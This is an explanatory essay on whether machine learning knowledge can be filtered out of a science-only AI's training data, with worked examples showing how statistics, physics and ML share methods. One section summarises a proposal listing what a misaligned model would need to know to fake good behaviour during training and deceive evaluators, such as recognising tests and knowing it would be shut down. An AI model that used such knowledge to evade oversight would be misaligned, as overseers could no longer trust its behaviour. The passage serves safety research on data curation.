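# Whether machine learning knowledge can be separated from statistics, optimization and applied mathematics

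## What it would mean to withhold machine learning knowledge from a science AI

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which people build programs by adjusting numbers until the program's output fits a set of examples. It produced today's AI systems, and some proposals for safer AI would withhold knowledge of it from certain systems. One such system is a science-only AI, which developers train for science, engineering and mathematics while deliberately withholding other subjects, in this case including machine learning. It would have to fit reaction rates to laboratory measurements, work out the layers of rock under a site from seismic records, and simulate how a protein moves, all without knowledge of how to train a neural network, the kind of program behind current AI. These requirements conflict because chemists, geophysicists and machine learning engineers all spend much of their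 time choosing numbers that make a mathematical model agree with data.

A science AI that knew no machine learning would have much less to contribute to AI development, which is the reason for withholding the subject. AI companies already use AI systems to help build the next ones, and according to the *Technical primer* published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026, the resulting speed-up could outpace the work of assessing risks and testing safeguards. In the most advanced form of this feedback loop, described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a system designs and develops its own successor. Anthropic calls this recursive self-improvement and says it has not reached that point.

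### Fitting a reaction rate and training a network

When a chemist heats a reacting mixture, the reaction often speeds up according to the Arrhenius law, k = A·exp(−E/RT), where k is the rate constant, T the temperature, R the gas constant, E the activation energy (the barrier the molecules must get over) and A a constant called the prefactor. The law is a model, a formula that turns inputs into predictions. A and E are its parameters, the numbers that must be estimated from data. Taking logarithms turns the law into a straight line, y = b + w·x, where y is ln k, x is 1/T, b is ln A and w is −E/R.

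To find w and b the chemist measures N pairs of x and y and picks a loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits its data. The usual choice is the average squared error:

L(w, b) = (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − b − w·xᵢ)²

The gradient is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. With two parameters it has two entries:

∂L/∂b = −(2/N) Σ (yᵢ − b − w·xᵢ)

∂L/∂w = −(2/N) Σ xᵢ·(yᵢ − b − w·xᵢ)

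If the measured points lie above the line on average, the entry for b is negative, so raising b lowers the loss. Each parameter is moved a small step against its entry, the entries are recomputed, and the process repeats until the line fits the data. In machine learning, this repeated adjustment is called training. For a straight line, a formula gives the best values directly, but when several reactions run together there is usually no such formula, so the chemist also has to search step by step.

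A neural network is a bigger model of the same sort. *An introduction to Neural Networks for Physicists* (de Miranda, de Lima and Farias, 2025) describes its unit, the artificial neuron, as a weighted sum of inputs plus a constant (the bias), passed through a further function (the activation function). The weights and biases are the parameters. In a deep neural network, the outputs of some neurons feed into others, layer after layer. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) treats the whole network as a single function with parameters, which has a loss and a gradient as the Arrhenius line does. The network differs from the line mostly in size and shape. A large language model has billions of parameters or more, and no single one represents anything as well defined as an activation energy.

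The Arrhenius line is a neuron without an activation function. *A Neural Network Inspired Formulation of Chemical Kinetics* (2020) puts the activation energies, divided by the gas constant, into a matrix of weights and the logarithms of the prefactors into the bias, and treats the output as a set of "Arrhenius neurons". *A Data-Driven Parametric Reduced-Order Chemical Kinetics Model Derived from Atomistic Simulations* (2026) first fitted two prefactors and two activation energies by ordinary numerical optimization. It then built the same model as a small network in Keras, a software library for neural networks, with those four numbers as the only trainable parameters. Both methods gave the same values.

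It would be hard to say that the researchers did chemistry the first time and machine learning the second. A rule could forbid the word "Keras", but that would withhold nothing useful from the chemist or from anyone who wanted to know how training works.

### STEM AI and the exclusion of human models

The idea of confining an AI system to science predates the worry about machine learning knowledge, and was originally meant to avoid the dangers of a system that models human beings. Hubinger (2020), then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a plan called STEM AI in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. The plan is to train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics, and to use transparency tools (methods for inspecting what a model computes internally) to check that it is not modeling anything outside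 those subjects.

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant describe those dangers in their essay *Thoughts on Human Models*. Suppose an AI system designs a city's transit network and people then review the design. If the system has a good model of its reviewers, the design may be good or may merely suit what they approve of, and they cannot easily tell which. If the system knows about transit but nothing about the reviewers, their approval is better evidence that the design is good. Kumar and Garrabrant add that an accurate picture of human psychology makes it much easier to hide activity from people or manipulate them.

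STEM AI does not exclude machine learning, which on a literal reading belongs inside the sandbox because it is abstract mathematics and engineering. Hubinger recognized part of the problem this can cause. A model that considers only scientific problems could still create other models, and those might consider things outside the sandbox. The proposed remedies were to prevent the model from running any search for goals of its own, or to make sure that any such search looks only at the immediate task, and neither involves removing a subject from the training data.

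Hubinger also conceded that STEM AI cannot do alignment work, meaning research on making AI systems pursue what people intend, because its safety depends on never thinking about people. The technology it produced might make advanced AI much easier to build without making it any more likely to be safe. Withholding machine learning knowledge would block the most direct way for this to happen, but a system that is excellent at physics and engineering could still make advanced AI easier to build in other ways, such as by designing faster chips.

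### The proposal to drop machine learning papers

The explicit proposal to remove the subject dates from 28 May 2023, when Beren Millidge posted *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* on a personal blog. Millidge holds a doctorate in machine learning and computational neuroscience and was then a cofounder of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. A nearly identical version, *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, appeared on a discussion forum.

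Millidge was more concerned about deception than self-improvement. The post contains two lists of what a misaligned model would need to know to behave well during training while holding other aims. To play along with training, the model must know that it is an AI in training, how stochastic gradient descent works (the step-by-step procedure above, run on small random batches of data), something about its own architecture, how training differs from later use, and what its overseers reward. To deceive evaluators, it must know, among other things, that people would probably switch it off if they saw its real aims, how to recognise a test, and roughly how researchers look inside models. Of the eleven items, only stochastic gradient descent and the methods for looking inside models are technical methods in the ordinary sense. Most of the others are facts about the model's own situation.

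The crude version of the remedy, which Millidge called the sledgehammer approach, removes from the training data the main online forums for alignment research and the machine learning papers on arXiv, the server where researchers post papers before journals publish them. Millidge guessed that this would "probably remove ~80% of the offending material", but didn't base the figure on a count. The figure also combines alignment writing with machine learning, so it doesn't show how much machine learning would survive in textbooks, software manuals, code and physics papers. When a forum reader objected that filtering out entire sites was too broad, Millidge agreed that this was the broadest and crudest version that would work, and liked the suggestion of having language models rank documents instead.

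Millidge anticipated four objections. One was that AI systems should help with alignment research and so need to read it. Millidge replied that developers could train a model without that material, screen it for safety, and only then teach it the subject. Another was that good training text is running short. Millidge thought this weak, since the forums are a tiny part of datasets that run to trillions of words and word fragments, and developers already discard text for legal reasons. A further objection was that a superintelligent system would infer whatever was missing. Millidge answered that this may be true but nobody yet knows, and that trying would take little effort.

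The remaining objection, that removing machine learning papers might make the model worse at everything else, matters most for a science-only AI. Millidge would have been surprised if removing data had this effect, "at least for just LW/AF data and not ML arxiv" (LW and AF are the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum). That excludes machine learning papers, which are the data at issue here.

Another claim is that the AI could not work out the withheld knowledge on its own. Millidge wrote on the forum that the information is almost certainly "not derivable from scratch". The blog makes the narrower claim that a model could not derive it from a tiny amount of information or from irrelevant information. Both versions are plausible for facts about a model's situation, since no amount of organic chemistry would reveal which company is running the computer or what its evaluators look for. Machine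 learning methods need a separate argument, because a science-only AI would already have a substantial amount of relevant knowledge, including the calculus and statistics of the Arrhenius fit, and might be able to rebuild the methods from these general tools.

Since 2023, the broader idea has moved from blog posts into official research agendas. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists training data curation among its priorities but cautions that experiments on it are expensive, error-prone and slow to give results.

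### Three meanings of "machine learning knowledge"

Much of the difficulty so far comes from the phrase itself, which runs together things that a developer would have to treat differently.

Machine learning knowledge can mean the statistics, calculus, numerical optimization and linear algebra used throughout the sciences. The Arrhenius fit uses only these tools, and an AI without them could not do a chemist's work.

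Withholding machine learning knowledge can mean withholding the field's named methods, such as the perceptron (the simplest artificial neuron), the autoencoder and the transformer. Researchers in other fields also regard some of the named methods as their own. De Miranda and colleagues count logistic regression and principal component analysis among the common machine learning algorithms, but a statistician would consider both part of statistics.

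It can also mean training know-how, which is what people have learned by experiment about the architectures, settings, data and scale that make large models work. A beginner's text, *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026), presents training as the calculus method of steepest descent and says that getting the method to work on industrial-scale networks took a lot of research. Physics and chemistry papers also contain small pieces of this know-how. De Miranda and colleagues call the choice of starting values for the weights an active area of research, since the best choice depends on the activation function, the loss and the problem. *Integral chemical reaction neural networks* (2026) describes networks whose parameters are rate constants and reaction orders, and which find the reactions in a mixture from concentrations measured over time. The user may have to set the number of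 allowed reactions by trial and error.

Companies keep some of this know-how secret. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that when METR, an evaluation organisation, estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress, Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence, supposedly because it might help others develop similar techniques. A developer who trains on public text doesn't need to filter out knowledge that companies never publish.

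Which meaning matters depends on why the developer is withholding the knowledge. A developer who fears deception, as Millidge did, wants the model not to know about its own situation, and none of the three meanings covers that kind of knowledge. If the developer instead fears that the system will help build other AI systems, this ignorance is of little use, because a system could be excellent at designing neural networks without knowing that it is an AI.

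### Three tests for a boundary

A line around machine learning is worth drawing only if it passes three tests, and passing one is no guarantee of passing another.

A subject passes the recognition test if one can tell, by a stated rule, whether a text or task belongs to it. Chess would more or less pass, because players record games in a notation rarely used for anything else, and a short list of words catches most of the remaining text. Machine learning is harder to separate from other subjects. In the physicists' tutorial by de Miranda and colleagues, one exercise trains a network to estimate gravitational acceleration from the motion of a pendulum, and the tutorial's keywords include both classical physics and neural networks. Keeping the tutorial would teach the AI some machine learning, but excluding it would require a reason for still allowing a pendulum fit done with other software.

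One test of a rule for withholding knowledge is whether the system can still do science as well without what the rule removes. An encouraging example is EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, which describes language models trained on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. A filter that looked only for listed words removed about 10% of the training data, much of it harmless, but did little damage to performance on most benchmarks. This supports filtering, though most benchmarks don't depend on the biology of pathogens the way nearly all quantitative science depends on optimization and statistics. Anthropic, which has researched how to separate dangerous skills from the rest of a model, acknowledges that some may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

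The recovery test is whether a learner would find it hard to work out what the developer removed by using what remains. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, a plan for building powerful learning systems that start with as little knowledge as possible, gave a clear example of knowledge that is hard to recover, the vocabulary of a language. Even a very capable learner cannot guess a dictionary, because nothing outside the language determines whether the words should be Chinese, English or Klingon. Drexler extended the point to most of the content of the biosciences, which rests on accidents of history, and to chemistry, which depends on physical quantities such as the mass of the electron. A general learner would presumably have to keep the formal sciences, which in Drexler's table include mathematics, statistics and computer science.

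By that sorting, the general tools would be kept, and the named methods are closely related to them. Training know-how looks more like vocabulary, since much of it records what happened when people tried things. It is unclear how much of it a strong reasoner could infer anyway. Drexler warned that it can be extraordinarily hard to judge how much can be inferred from a given body of knowledge.

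## Probability models shared by statistics, physics and machine learning

The chemist who fitted the Arrhenius line used the average squared error as the loss. That choice follows from an assumption about measurement errors, and a different assumption gives the loss that developers use to train language models. Both losses come from maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable.

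### From a probability distribution to a loss

The modeler assumes a probability distribution for the data, then writes the probability of the whole data set as a function of the distribution's parameters. This function is the likelihood. The modeler then searches for the parameters that minimize its negative logarithm.

Suppose each measurement equals the line's prediction plus random noise, and the noise follows a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The probability density of one measurement is

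p(yᵢ) = (1/√(2πσ²)) · exp(−(yᵢ − b − w·xᵢ)²/(2σ²))

If the errors are independent, the likelihood is the product of N such terms. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and because it always rises with its argument, it leaves the best parameters where they were:

−ln(likelihood) = (1/(2σ²)) Σ (yᵢ − b − w·xᵢ)² + N·ln √(2πσ²)

The last term doesn't contain w or b, and the factor 1/(2σ²) doesn't change which values of w and b give the minimum. That leaves the sum of squared errors, so least squares is maximum likelihood under Gaussian noise. Since y in the Arrhenius fit is the logarithm of the rate constant, the chemist has in effect assumed that errors in the rate constant are a roughly constant percentage of its value. Someone who expects outliers might assume a heavier-tailed distribution, which would give a different loss, such as the sum of absolute errors.

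Many experiments have only two outcomes: the patient recovers or doesn't, the detector fires or stays silent. Write the outcome as y = 1 or y = 0, and let p be the probability that y = 1. The probability of the outcome that occurred is pʸ(1−p)¹⁻ʸ, and its negative logarithm is

−y·ln p − (1−y)·ln(1−p)

Machine learning researchers call this the cross-entropy loss. It is small when the model gave a high probability to what happened, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

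The model has to produce a probability p between 0 and 1, but a straight line also takes values outside that range. Logistic regression, a standard method in medicine and the social sciences, passes the line through the logistic function g(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so that p = g(b + w·x). This is an artificial neuron with g as its activation function, so fitting a logistic regression is the same as training a neural network with one unit.

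Warren Sarle, of the statistical software company SAS, extended the point to larger networks in *Neural Networks and Statistical Models* (1994). He translated neural network terms into statistical ones and argued that multilayer perceptrons, the most common networks of the time, are "nothing more than nonlinear regression and discriminant models" (discriminant models sort cases into classes). A few networks, such as self-organizing maps, had no exact statistical counterpart. Sarle also advised data analysts to ignore the field's own training methods, since the standard algorithms for nonlinear regression could fit most of these models orders of magnitude faster on an ordinary computer. That advice was for networks of at most a few thousand neurons and is of little use for training today's models, but his description of what the models are remains accurate.

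A language model predicts the next word fragment from tens of thousands of candidates. The network gives each candidate k a score zₖ and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, pₖ = exp(zₖ)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). With two candidates, softmax reduces to the logistic function of the difference between their scores. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability given to the fragment that actually came next. The main stage of training a language model is therefore maximum likelihood on a very large scale.

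### A dose-response fit by hand

Three patients receive a drug at doses x = −1, 1 and 2, measured on a logarithmic scale where 0 is a reference dose. The first doesn't respond and the other two do, so y = 0, 1, 1. To keep the arithmetic short, we leave out the intercept b, so p = g(w·x), and we add up the losses without averaging them.

At w = 0 the model gives every patient a probability of one half. Each contributes ln 2 to the loss, for a total of 2.08. Differentiating the cross-entropy gives

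∂L/∂w = Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)·xᵢ

which is prediction minus observation, times the input. Apart from a constant factor, the gradient for the Arrhenius line has the same form. Here it is (0.5)(−1) + (−0.5)(1) + (−0.5)(2) = −2. Moving against the gradient with a step size of 0.5 takes w from 0 to 1, and the loss falls to 0.75. A second step takes w to about 1.39 and the loss to 0.51.

The search for the best w never finishes because the data are separable: every patient above the reference dose responded and the one below it didn't. A larger w always fits better, with the loss falling from 0.013 at w = 5 to below 0.0001 at w = 10. The best curve would be a vertical step at zero, which no finite w can produce. As w grows, the model approaches certainty about all future patients, even though it was fitted to only three.

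Statisticians met this problem in ordinary work. In a reply printed with Breiman's *Statistical Modeling* (2001), an essay on two styles of data analysis, David Cox noted that complete separation is quite likely in logistic regression with many explanatory variables, and that mainstream statisticians distrust the result because the estimated boundary is unstable. Large neural networks have so many parameters that they can often fit their training data perfectly. Why they still predict well on new data is a separate question.

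### One penalty with four names

The usual remedy is regularization, a penalty added to the loss that favours simpler or smaller parameter values. The commonest penalty uses the square of the parameter:

L(w) + (λ/2)·w²

The number λ sets the penalty's strength. For the three patients, λ = 1 gives a minimum at w ≈ 0.88 and the weaker penalty λ = 0.1 gives one at w ≈ 2.2, so w no longer grows without limit.

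A Bayesian statistician can derive the same expression without starting from a penalty. The statistician expresses a belief about w before seeing the data as a probability distribution, called the prior, and multiplies it by the likelihood. If the prior is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation τ, its negative logarithm is w²/(2τ²) plus a constant. Adding this to the loss gives the formula above with λ = 1/τ². Choosing λ = 1 amounts to believing beforehand that the odds are about two to one that w lies between −1 and 1.

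With squared error in place of cross-entropy, and many parameters collected into a list w, the same recipe gives

‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

where X is the table of inputs and the double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers. (After rescaling, λ is now σ²/τ², the ratio of the noise variance to the prior variance.) Statisticians call minimizing this ridge regression. A geophysicist working from seismic records replaces X with a matrix describing how waves travel, replaces w with the properties of the rock layers, and calls the method Tikhonov regularization. Its general form can also penalize abrupt changes between neighbouring layers, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior under which neighbouring layers tend to be alike.

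Machine learning engineers know the penalty as weight decay, a name that comes from what it does to a training step. The gradient of (λ/2)w² is λw, so plain gradient descent with step size η becomes

w ← w − η(∂L/∂w + λw) = (1 − ηλ)·w − η·∂L/∂w

Each step first shrinks the weight by a fixed fraction and then moves it against the gradient of the loss. With plain gradient descent, shrinking the weights directly is equivalent to adding the penalty to the loss. The two methods give different results with optimizers that rescale the step for each parameter separately.

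Bradley Efron, another statistician who replied to Breiman, explained why such devices had become so important. Much of twentieth-century statistics relied on estimates with little or no bias, which are right or nearly right on average but need many more data points than parameters. The new algorithms sometimes had more parameters than data points. Efron argued that their success had to rest on some form of biased estimation, and gave regularization as the most direct example. The penalty on w biases the estimate by pulling it toward zero, whatever the true value is. Sarle described the intuition behind small weights for one type of network, where they seem to produce a smoother relation between input and output.

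A science-only AI that can carry out a seismic inversion therefore already knows the method behind weight decay. It lacks only the name and the experience of which λ suits a large network.

### Kriging and Gaussian processes

Geostatistics is an even closer match. Danie Krige, a South African mining engineer, estimated the gold content of ore between boreholes, and his work led to the method called kriging. It starts from a covariance function k, which describes how strongly the values at two places tend to vary together. The covariance is usually high between nearby places and low between distant ones.

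Let y be the list of measured values, expressed as departures from a known average. Let K be the matrix of covariances between the boreholes, k* the list of covariances between each borehole and the place of interest, and σ² the variance of the measurement noise. The geologist predicts with a weighted sum aᵀy and wants the weights that minimize the expected squared error, which is

k(s*, s*) − 2aᵀk* + aᵀ(K + σ²I)a

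with s* the place of interest and I the identity matrix. Setting the derivative to zero gives a = (K + σ²I)⁻¹k*, so the prediction is

k*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

A machine learning researcher derives the kriging formula from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. Conditioning that distribution on the measurements gives a mean equal to the kriging prediction and a variance equal to kriging's expected squared error.

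For example, suppose two boreholes are 2 km apart, the covariance falls off as e⁻ᵈ, where d is the distance in kilometres, and there is no measurement noise. At the midpoint, each borehole gets a weight of 0.32. If the measured grades are 3 and 1 units above average, the prediction is 1.3 units above average, with a variance of 0.76, compared with 1 without the boreholes. A geologist and a machine learning researcher would get the same result from this calculation. In practice, geologists often estimate the average as well and have their own conventions for choosing k, but these are variations within the same framework.

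Ridge regression is a special case of kriging. If y = w·x and w has a Gaussian prior with variance τ², the covariance between the values at x and x′ is τ²xx′, and using this as k in the kriging formula gives the ridge prediction. In a doctoral thesis of the mid-1990s, Radford Neal showed that a neural network with one hidden layer and suitably scaled random weights becomes a Gaussian process as the number of hidden neurons grows without limit, because its output is a sum of many small independent contributions, and such sums tend toward a Gaussian. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Neural nets vs. regression models* (2019), recalls asking Neal around 1994 to try the thesis's networks on survey data, to see how they compared with a form of logistic regression.

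### From the Ising model to Hopfield networks and Boltzmann machines

Machine learning shares fitting methods with physics, and some of its models also began as models of matter. In the Ising model of a magnet, each atom is a tiny magnet that points up (mᵢ = +1) or down (mᵢ = −1), and the energy is E = −J Σ mᵢmⱼ, summed over neighbouring pairs. When J is positive, neighbours that point the same way lower the energy, so the atoms tend to line up.

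John Hopfield, a theoretical physicist, used the same structure in 1982 to build a memory. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) gives the two equations of the model. Each node sᵢ is 0 or 1, each pair of nodes has its own coupling wᵢⱼ = wⱼᵢ, and

hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼsⱼ,  E = −Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ (over all pairs)

A node switches to 1 if hᵢ is positive and to 0 otherwise. Switching node i from 0 to 1 changes the energy by −hᵢ, and switching it back changes the energy by +hᵢ, so under this rule a switch never raises the energy. The network keeps switching until it settles at a local minimum of the energy. The couplings are set from the patterns to be remembered, so that each pattern is a local minimum. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024) explains that a network that starts from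 a damaged picture then moves toward the stored picture most like it. Physicists could read hᵢ as the field that the other atoms in a magnet exert on one atom, and they used the theory of spin glasses, which are magnets with irregular couplings, to work out how many memories the network could hold.

Between 1983 and 1985 Geoffrey Hinton, Terrence Sejnowski and others added chance. Their Boltzmann machine gives each state of the network the probability that statistical physics gives a system at temperature T:

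P(s) = exp(−E(s)/T)/Z

where Z is the sum of the exponentials over all states, and the energy now includes a bias θᵢ for each node. Turning node i on lowers the energy by hᵢ + θᵢ, so the odds that it is on, given the other nodes, are exp((hᵢ + θᵢ)/T) to 1. Its probability of being on is g((hᵢ + θᵢ)/T). This is the curve from the dose-response fit, and each node of a Boltzmann machine is a logistic regression on all the others.

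Training is maximum likelihood once more. If every node is visible in the data, differentiating the log-likelihood gives

∂ln(likelihood)/∂wᵢⱼ = (N/T)·(average of sᵢsⱼ in the data − average of sᵢsⱼ in the model)

The coupling between two nodes grows if they are on together more often in the data than in the model. Physicists use the same equation to infer the couplings inside a material from observed correlations, which they call the inverse Ising problem. Biologists use a version with more than two states per node to infer which parts of a protein touch. Hinton's machine also has hidden nodes that don't appear in the data, so the average over the data needs a simulation too. The Academy notes that having to simulate both averages made the original algorithm very slow.

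The softmax function at the end of a language model also belongs to this family. Salazar (2021), in *Nonequilibrium thermodynamics of self-supervised learning*, describes it as a Gibbs distribution, another name for Boltzmann's formula, with the scores corresponding to negative energies.

Hopfield and Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for this work, but the physics alone did not lead to modern networks. According to the Academy, many researchers in the 1990s thought that densely connected networks with many layers were unattainable. In the 2000s Hinton and colleagues got them to work by first training each layer in turn as a restricted Boltzmann machine, a version with fewer connections. Researchers later found other methods that worked as well without this stage. Someone who knew statistical mechanics thoroughly would know the energy function, but might not guess that layer-by-layer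 training would help, or that it would later prove unnecessary.

### From nonequilibrium thermodynamics to diffusion models

Diffusion models, now widely used to generate images, came from a different part of physics. A drop of ink in water spreads until the water is evenly coloured. Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, did something similar to data, destroying its structure in many small steps and training a model to reverse them. Each forward step shrinks the data slightly and adds Gaussian noise:

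q(xₜ | xₜ₋₁) = 𝒩(xₜ; √(1−βₜ)·xₜ₋₁, βₜI)

The notation means that xₜ is Gaussian with mean √(1−βₜ)·xₜ₋₁ and variance βₜ. If xₜ₋₁ has variance 1, then xₜ has variance (1−βₜ) + βₜ = 1, so the scale stays constant while the original signal fades. With β = 0.01 at every step, less than 1% of an original pixel value remains after 1,000 steps. The result is almost pure noise, which is easy to generate.

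The model generates data by running the steps backwards. A result in probability theory from 1949 makes this practical: if the forward steps are small enough, each reverse step is also Gaussian. The model therefore needs only the mean and variance of each reverse step,

p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) = 𝒩(xₜ₋₁; f_μ(xₜ, t), f_Σ(xₜ, t))

and training means finding the functions f_μ and f_Σ. The likelihood itself involves an integral over every path from noise to data, which is far too large to compute directly. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues borrowed an idea from the Jarzynski equality, which recovers equilibrium energies from measurements on systems pushed out of equilibrium. They averaged the ratio of reverse to forward probabilities over forward paths and derived a lower bound on the log-likelihood that a computer can evaluate. The bound becomes exact in the limit that thermodynamics calls quasi-static, where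 changes happen infinitely slowly.

Maximizing the bound turns learning a complicated distribution into regression, the same kind of problem as fitting the Arrhenius line. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues used neural networks for f_μ and f_Σ but said many other ways of fitting functions would also work. In one test, the data were strings of 20 binary digits with a 1 in every fifth place. There are five such strings, so a perfect model scores log₂(1/5) = −2.32 bits per string, and their model scored at least −2.41.

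Parts of the work would be much harder to derive from physics. The image models used a purpose-built network that processed each picture at several scales. The size of the first noise step had to stay fixed to prevent overfitting, in which a model fits accidents of the training data. An earlier version of the paper reported better scores on a set of small photographs because the model had learned that pixel values come in 256 discrete levels. Adding a little random noise to the pixels fixed this. Nothing in thermodynamics suggests that problem, which somebody found while training models by noticing that the scores were suspiciously good.

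### Whether the fields differ in aim

If the fields share so much mathematics, perhaps they differ in how people use it. On this view, a statistician fits a model to explain something and a machine learning engineer fits one to predict. Breiman's essay is the best-known source for this contrast. In Breiman's account, members of the data modeling culture assume a particular random process behind the data, estimate its parameters and interpret them. Members of the algorithmic modeling culture treat the process as unknown, look for any function that predicts well, and test it on data not used for fitting. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the first culture and 2% in the second, along with many people in other fields.

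Breiman listed logistic regression under data modeling and neural networks under algorithmic modeling. Logistic regression is a neural network with one unit, so the division can't be based on formulas. In another reply to the essay, Bruce Hoadley described using logistic regression at Fair, Isaac, a credit-scoring company, to predict which borrowers would fall behind. The model had 162 coefficients, and nearly all of them failed the usual significance tests. Hoadley ignored the tests, looked only at predictions for new borrowers, and found that the model slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. He remarked that his model was really a sophisticated neural network itself.

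The aims don't correspond to the fields either. Efron pointed out that testing a drug is a kind of prediction, because the question is whether a result in 20 patients would hold for all possible patients. Emanuel Parzen observed that Student's t-test, now a standard scientific tool, was first developed to make better Guinness. One of Breiman's own examples of algorithmic modeling came from chemistry. A decision tree, which is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, predicted from a compound's mass spectrum whether it contained chlorine, and was right 95% of the time. Twenty years later, in *The Two Cultures*, Robert Kass objected that Breiman had taken one component of science for the whole by putting prediction first and explanation second.

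A better argument for a real difference implies that an aim can itself be mathematical. In *Statistics in the Age of AI*, Sosa and Betancourt (2026) hold that description, prediction, causal inference and decision are mathematically distinct tasks. Each has its own target, the quantity the analyst wants to know, and the data may determine one target without determining another. Suppose thousands of medical records show that patients on higher doses recover more often. The drug may work, or it may do nothing while doctors give higher doses to patients who were going to recover anyway. Both cases can produce exactly the same records. An analyst can predict recovery from a recorded dose equally well in either case, but the effect of raising a patient's dose differs between them. Sosa and Betancourt prove that when two possible states of the world give identical data but different targets, no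 estimation method can converge on the right answer in both, however much data or computing power it has.

So the view that the fields differ in aim and share their mathematics is about half right. They share the likelihood, the loss and the penalty, but the theory of what data can establish depends on whether the question is causal or predictive. Scientists ask both kinds of question, so this difference doesn't set machine learning apart. Concern with uncertainty doesn't separate the fields cleanly either. A speaker in *"Rebuilding" Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026), a discussion among statisticians, said that statistics is distinguished by its concern with ranges as well as single best guesses, but Gaussian processes, a standard machine learning method, give a variance for every prediction.

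As for the recognition test, a rule based on formulas would fail on most of the material in this section, because the same object turns up under several names:

| What it is | Statistics | Physical and earth sciences | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing parameters from data | estimation | calibration, inversion | training |
| Squared penalty on the parameters | ridge regression | Tikhonov regularization | weight decay |
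| Prediction from a covariance function | best linear prediction | kriging | Gaussian process regression |
| Exponentials of scores, divided by their sum | multinomial logistic regression | Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution | softmax |

A rule based on vocabulary would be better at finding texts. *Reflections on the Future of Statistics Education in a Technological Era* (Alexander, Gaskell and Davies, 2026) describes the distinctions between statistics, machine learning and AI as often blurred, but it also describes two communities with different habits. Statisticians often publish new methods as R packages, while machine learning researchers and engineers mostly work in Python with libraries such as PyTorch. A filter could detect those signs fairly reliably, but it would remove only the right-hand column of the table, and a reader could recover every formula in that column from the other two.

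*Statistics at a Crossroads; Who is for the Challenge?* (2025) finds the methods of statistics and AI closely related "if not identical", but says that statistics does not share AI's goal of imitating humans to build autonomous learning systems. A developer could try to exclude texts whose purpose is to build such systems and keep those that use a fitted model to learn about something else. This rule is more promising than one that separates prediction from explanation, but it would still let through some machine learning knowledge from particle physics. Neural networks became a standard tool there in the 1990s, and physicists used them in the analysis that led to the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012. Because the purpose of that work was to find a particle, the rule would keep it, along with whatever the physicists wrote about how to train the networks.

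## Computing gradients by backpropagation and the adjoint method

Reducing any loss step by step requires its gradient. For the Arrhenius line, two short formulas gave the gradient. The output of a large network or a weather model comes from a long chain of calculations, and a parameter near the start affects the loss only through the calculations that follow. Machine learning engineers compute the gradient of a layered model by backpropagation, which works backwards from the loss using the chain rule of calculus. Control theorists and physical scientists call the same computation the adjoint method.

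### Working backwards through two steps

Fresh water flows through a tank of dye, and a fraction a of the dye remains after each hour. The concentration starts at x₀ = 4, so the model predicts

x₁ = a·x₀,  x₂ = a·x₁

After two hours, an engineer measures y = 2 and wants to know a. The loss is ½(x₂ − y)². With a first guess of a = 0.5, the forward calculation gives x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, so the prediction is too low and the loss is 0.5.

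The engineer now works backwards. For each concentration, let λ be the rate at which the loss changes when that concentration changes and the later ones change with it:

λ₂ = x₂ − y = −1

λ₁ = a·λ₂ = −0.5

The second number is half the first because only half of any extra dye at hour one is still there at hour two. The parameter a acts once in each hour. A small change in a during the second hour changes x₂ by x₁ times as much, and during the first hour it changes x₁ by x₀ times as much. The gradient adds the two effects:

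λ₂·x₁ + λ₁·x₀ = (−1)(2) + (−0.5)(4) = −4

It is negative, so a should go up. A step size of 0.05 moves a from 0.5 to 0.7, and the loss falls to 0.0008. (The exact answer is √0.5, or about 0.707.)

The same arithmetic trains a neural network. Call x₀ the input, x₁ the output of a first layer with one neuron, and x₂ the output of a second layer. Give each layer its own weight, so that x₁ = w₁·x₀ and x₂ = w₂·x₁, and start both weights at 0.5. The forward and backward numbers are the same as before, but now the two products stay separate:

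∂L/∂w₂ = λ₂·x₁ = −2

∂L/∂w₁ = λ₁·x₀ = −2

These are the backpropagation gradients of the two-layer network. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, so the engineer adds the gradients and gets −4 again. If the flow of water had changed after the first hour, the tank would have two parameters, and their gradients would stay separate, as they do in the two-layer network.

Real networks add activation functions and many neurons per layer. If x₂ = g(w₂·x₁), the backward step also multiplies by the slope of g at w₂·x₁, as it would for any nonlinear physical process. With many neurons, the weight becomes a matrix W, and the backward step multiplies by its transpose Wᵀ, which has the rows and columns swapped. The transpose is also called the adjoint, hence the name "adjoint method".

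### What a gradient costs

The backward method computes a gradient with one forward run and one backward run, however many parameters the model has. The obvious alternative is to change each parameter slightly in turn, rerun the model and measure how much the loss changes. With n parameters this takes n + 1 runs, so a network with a billion parameters would need about a billion runs for one training step.

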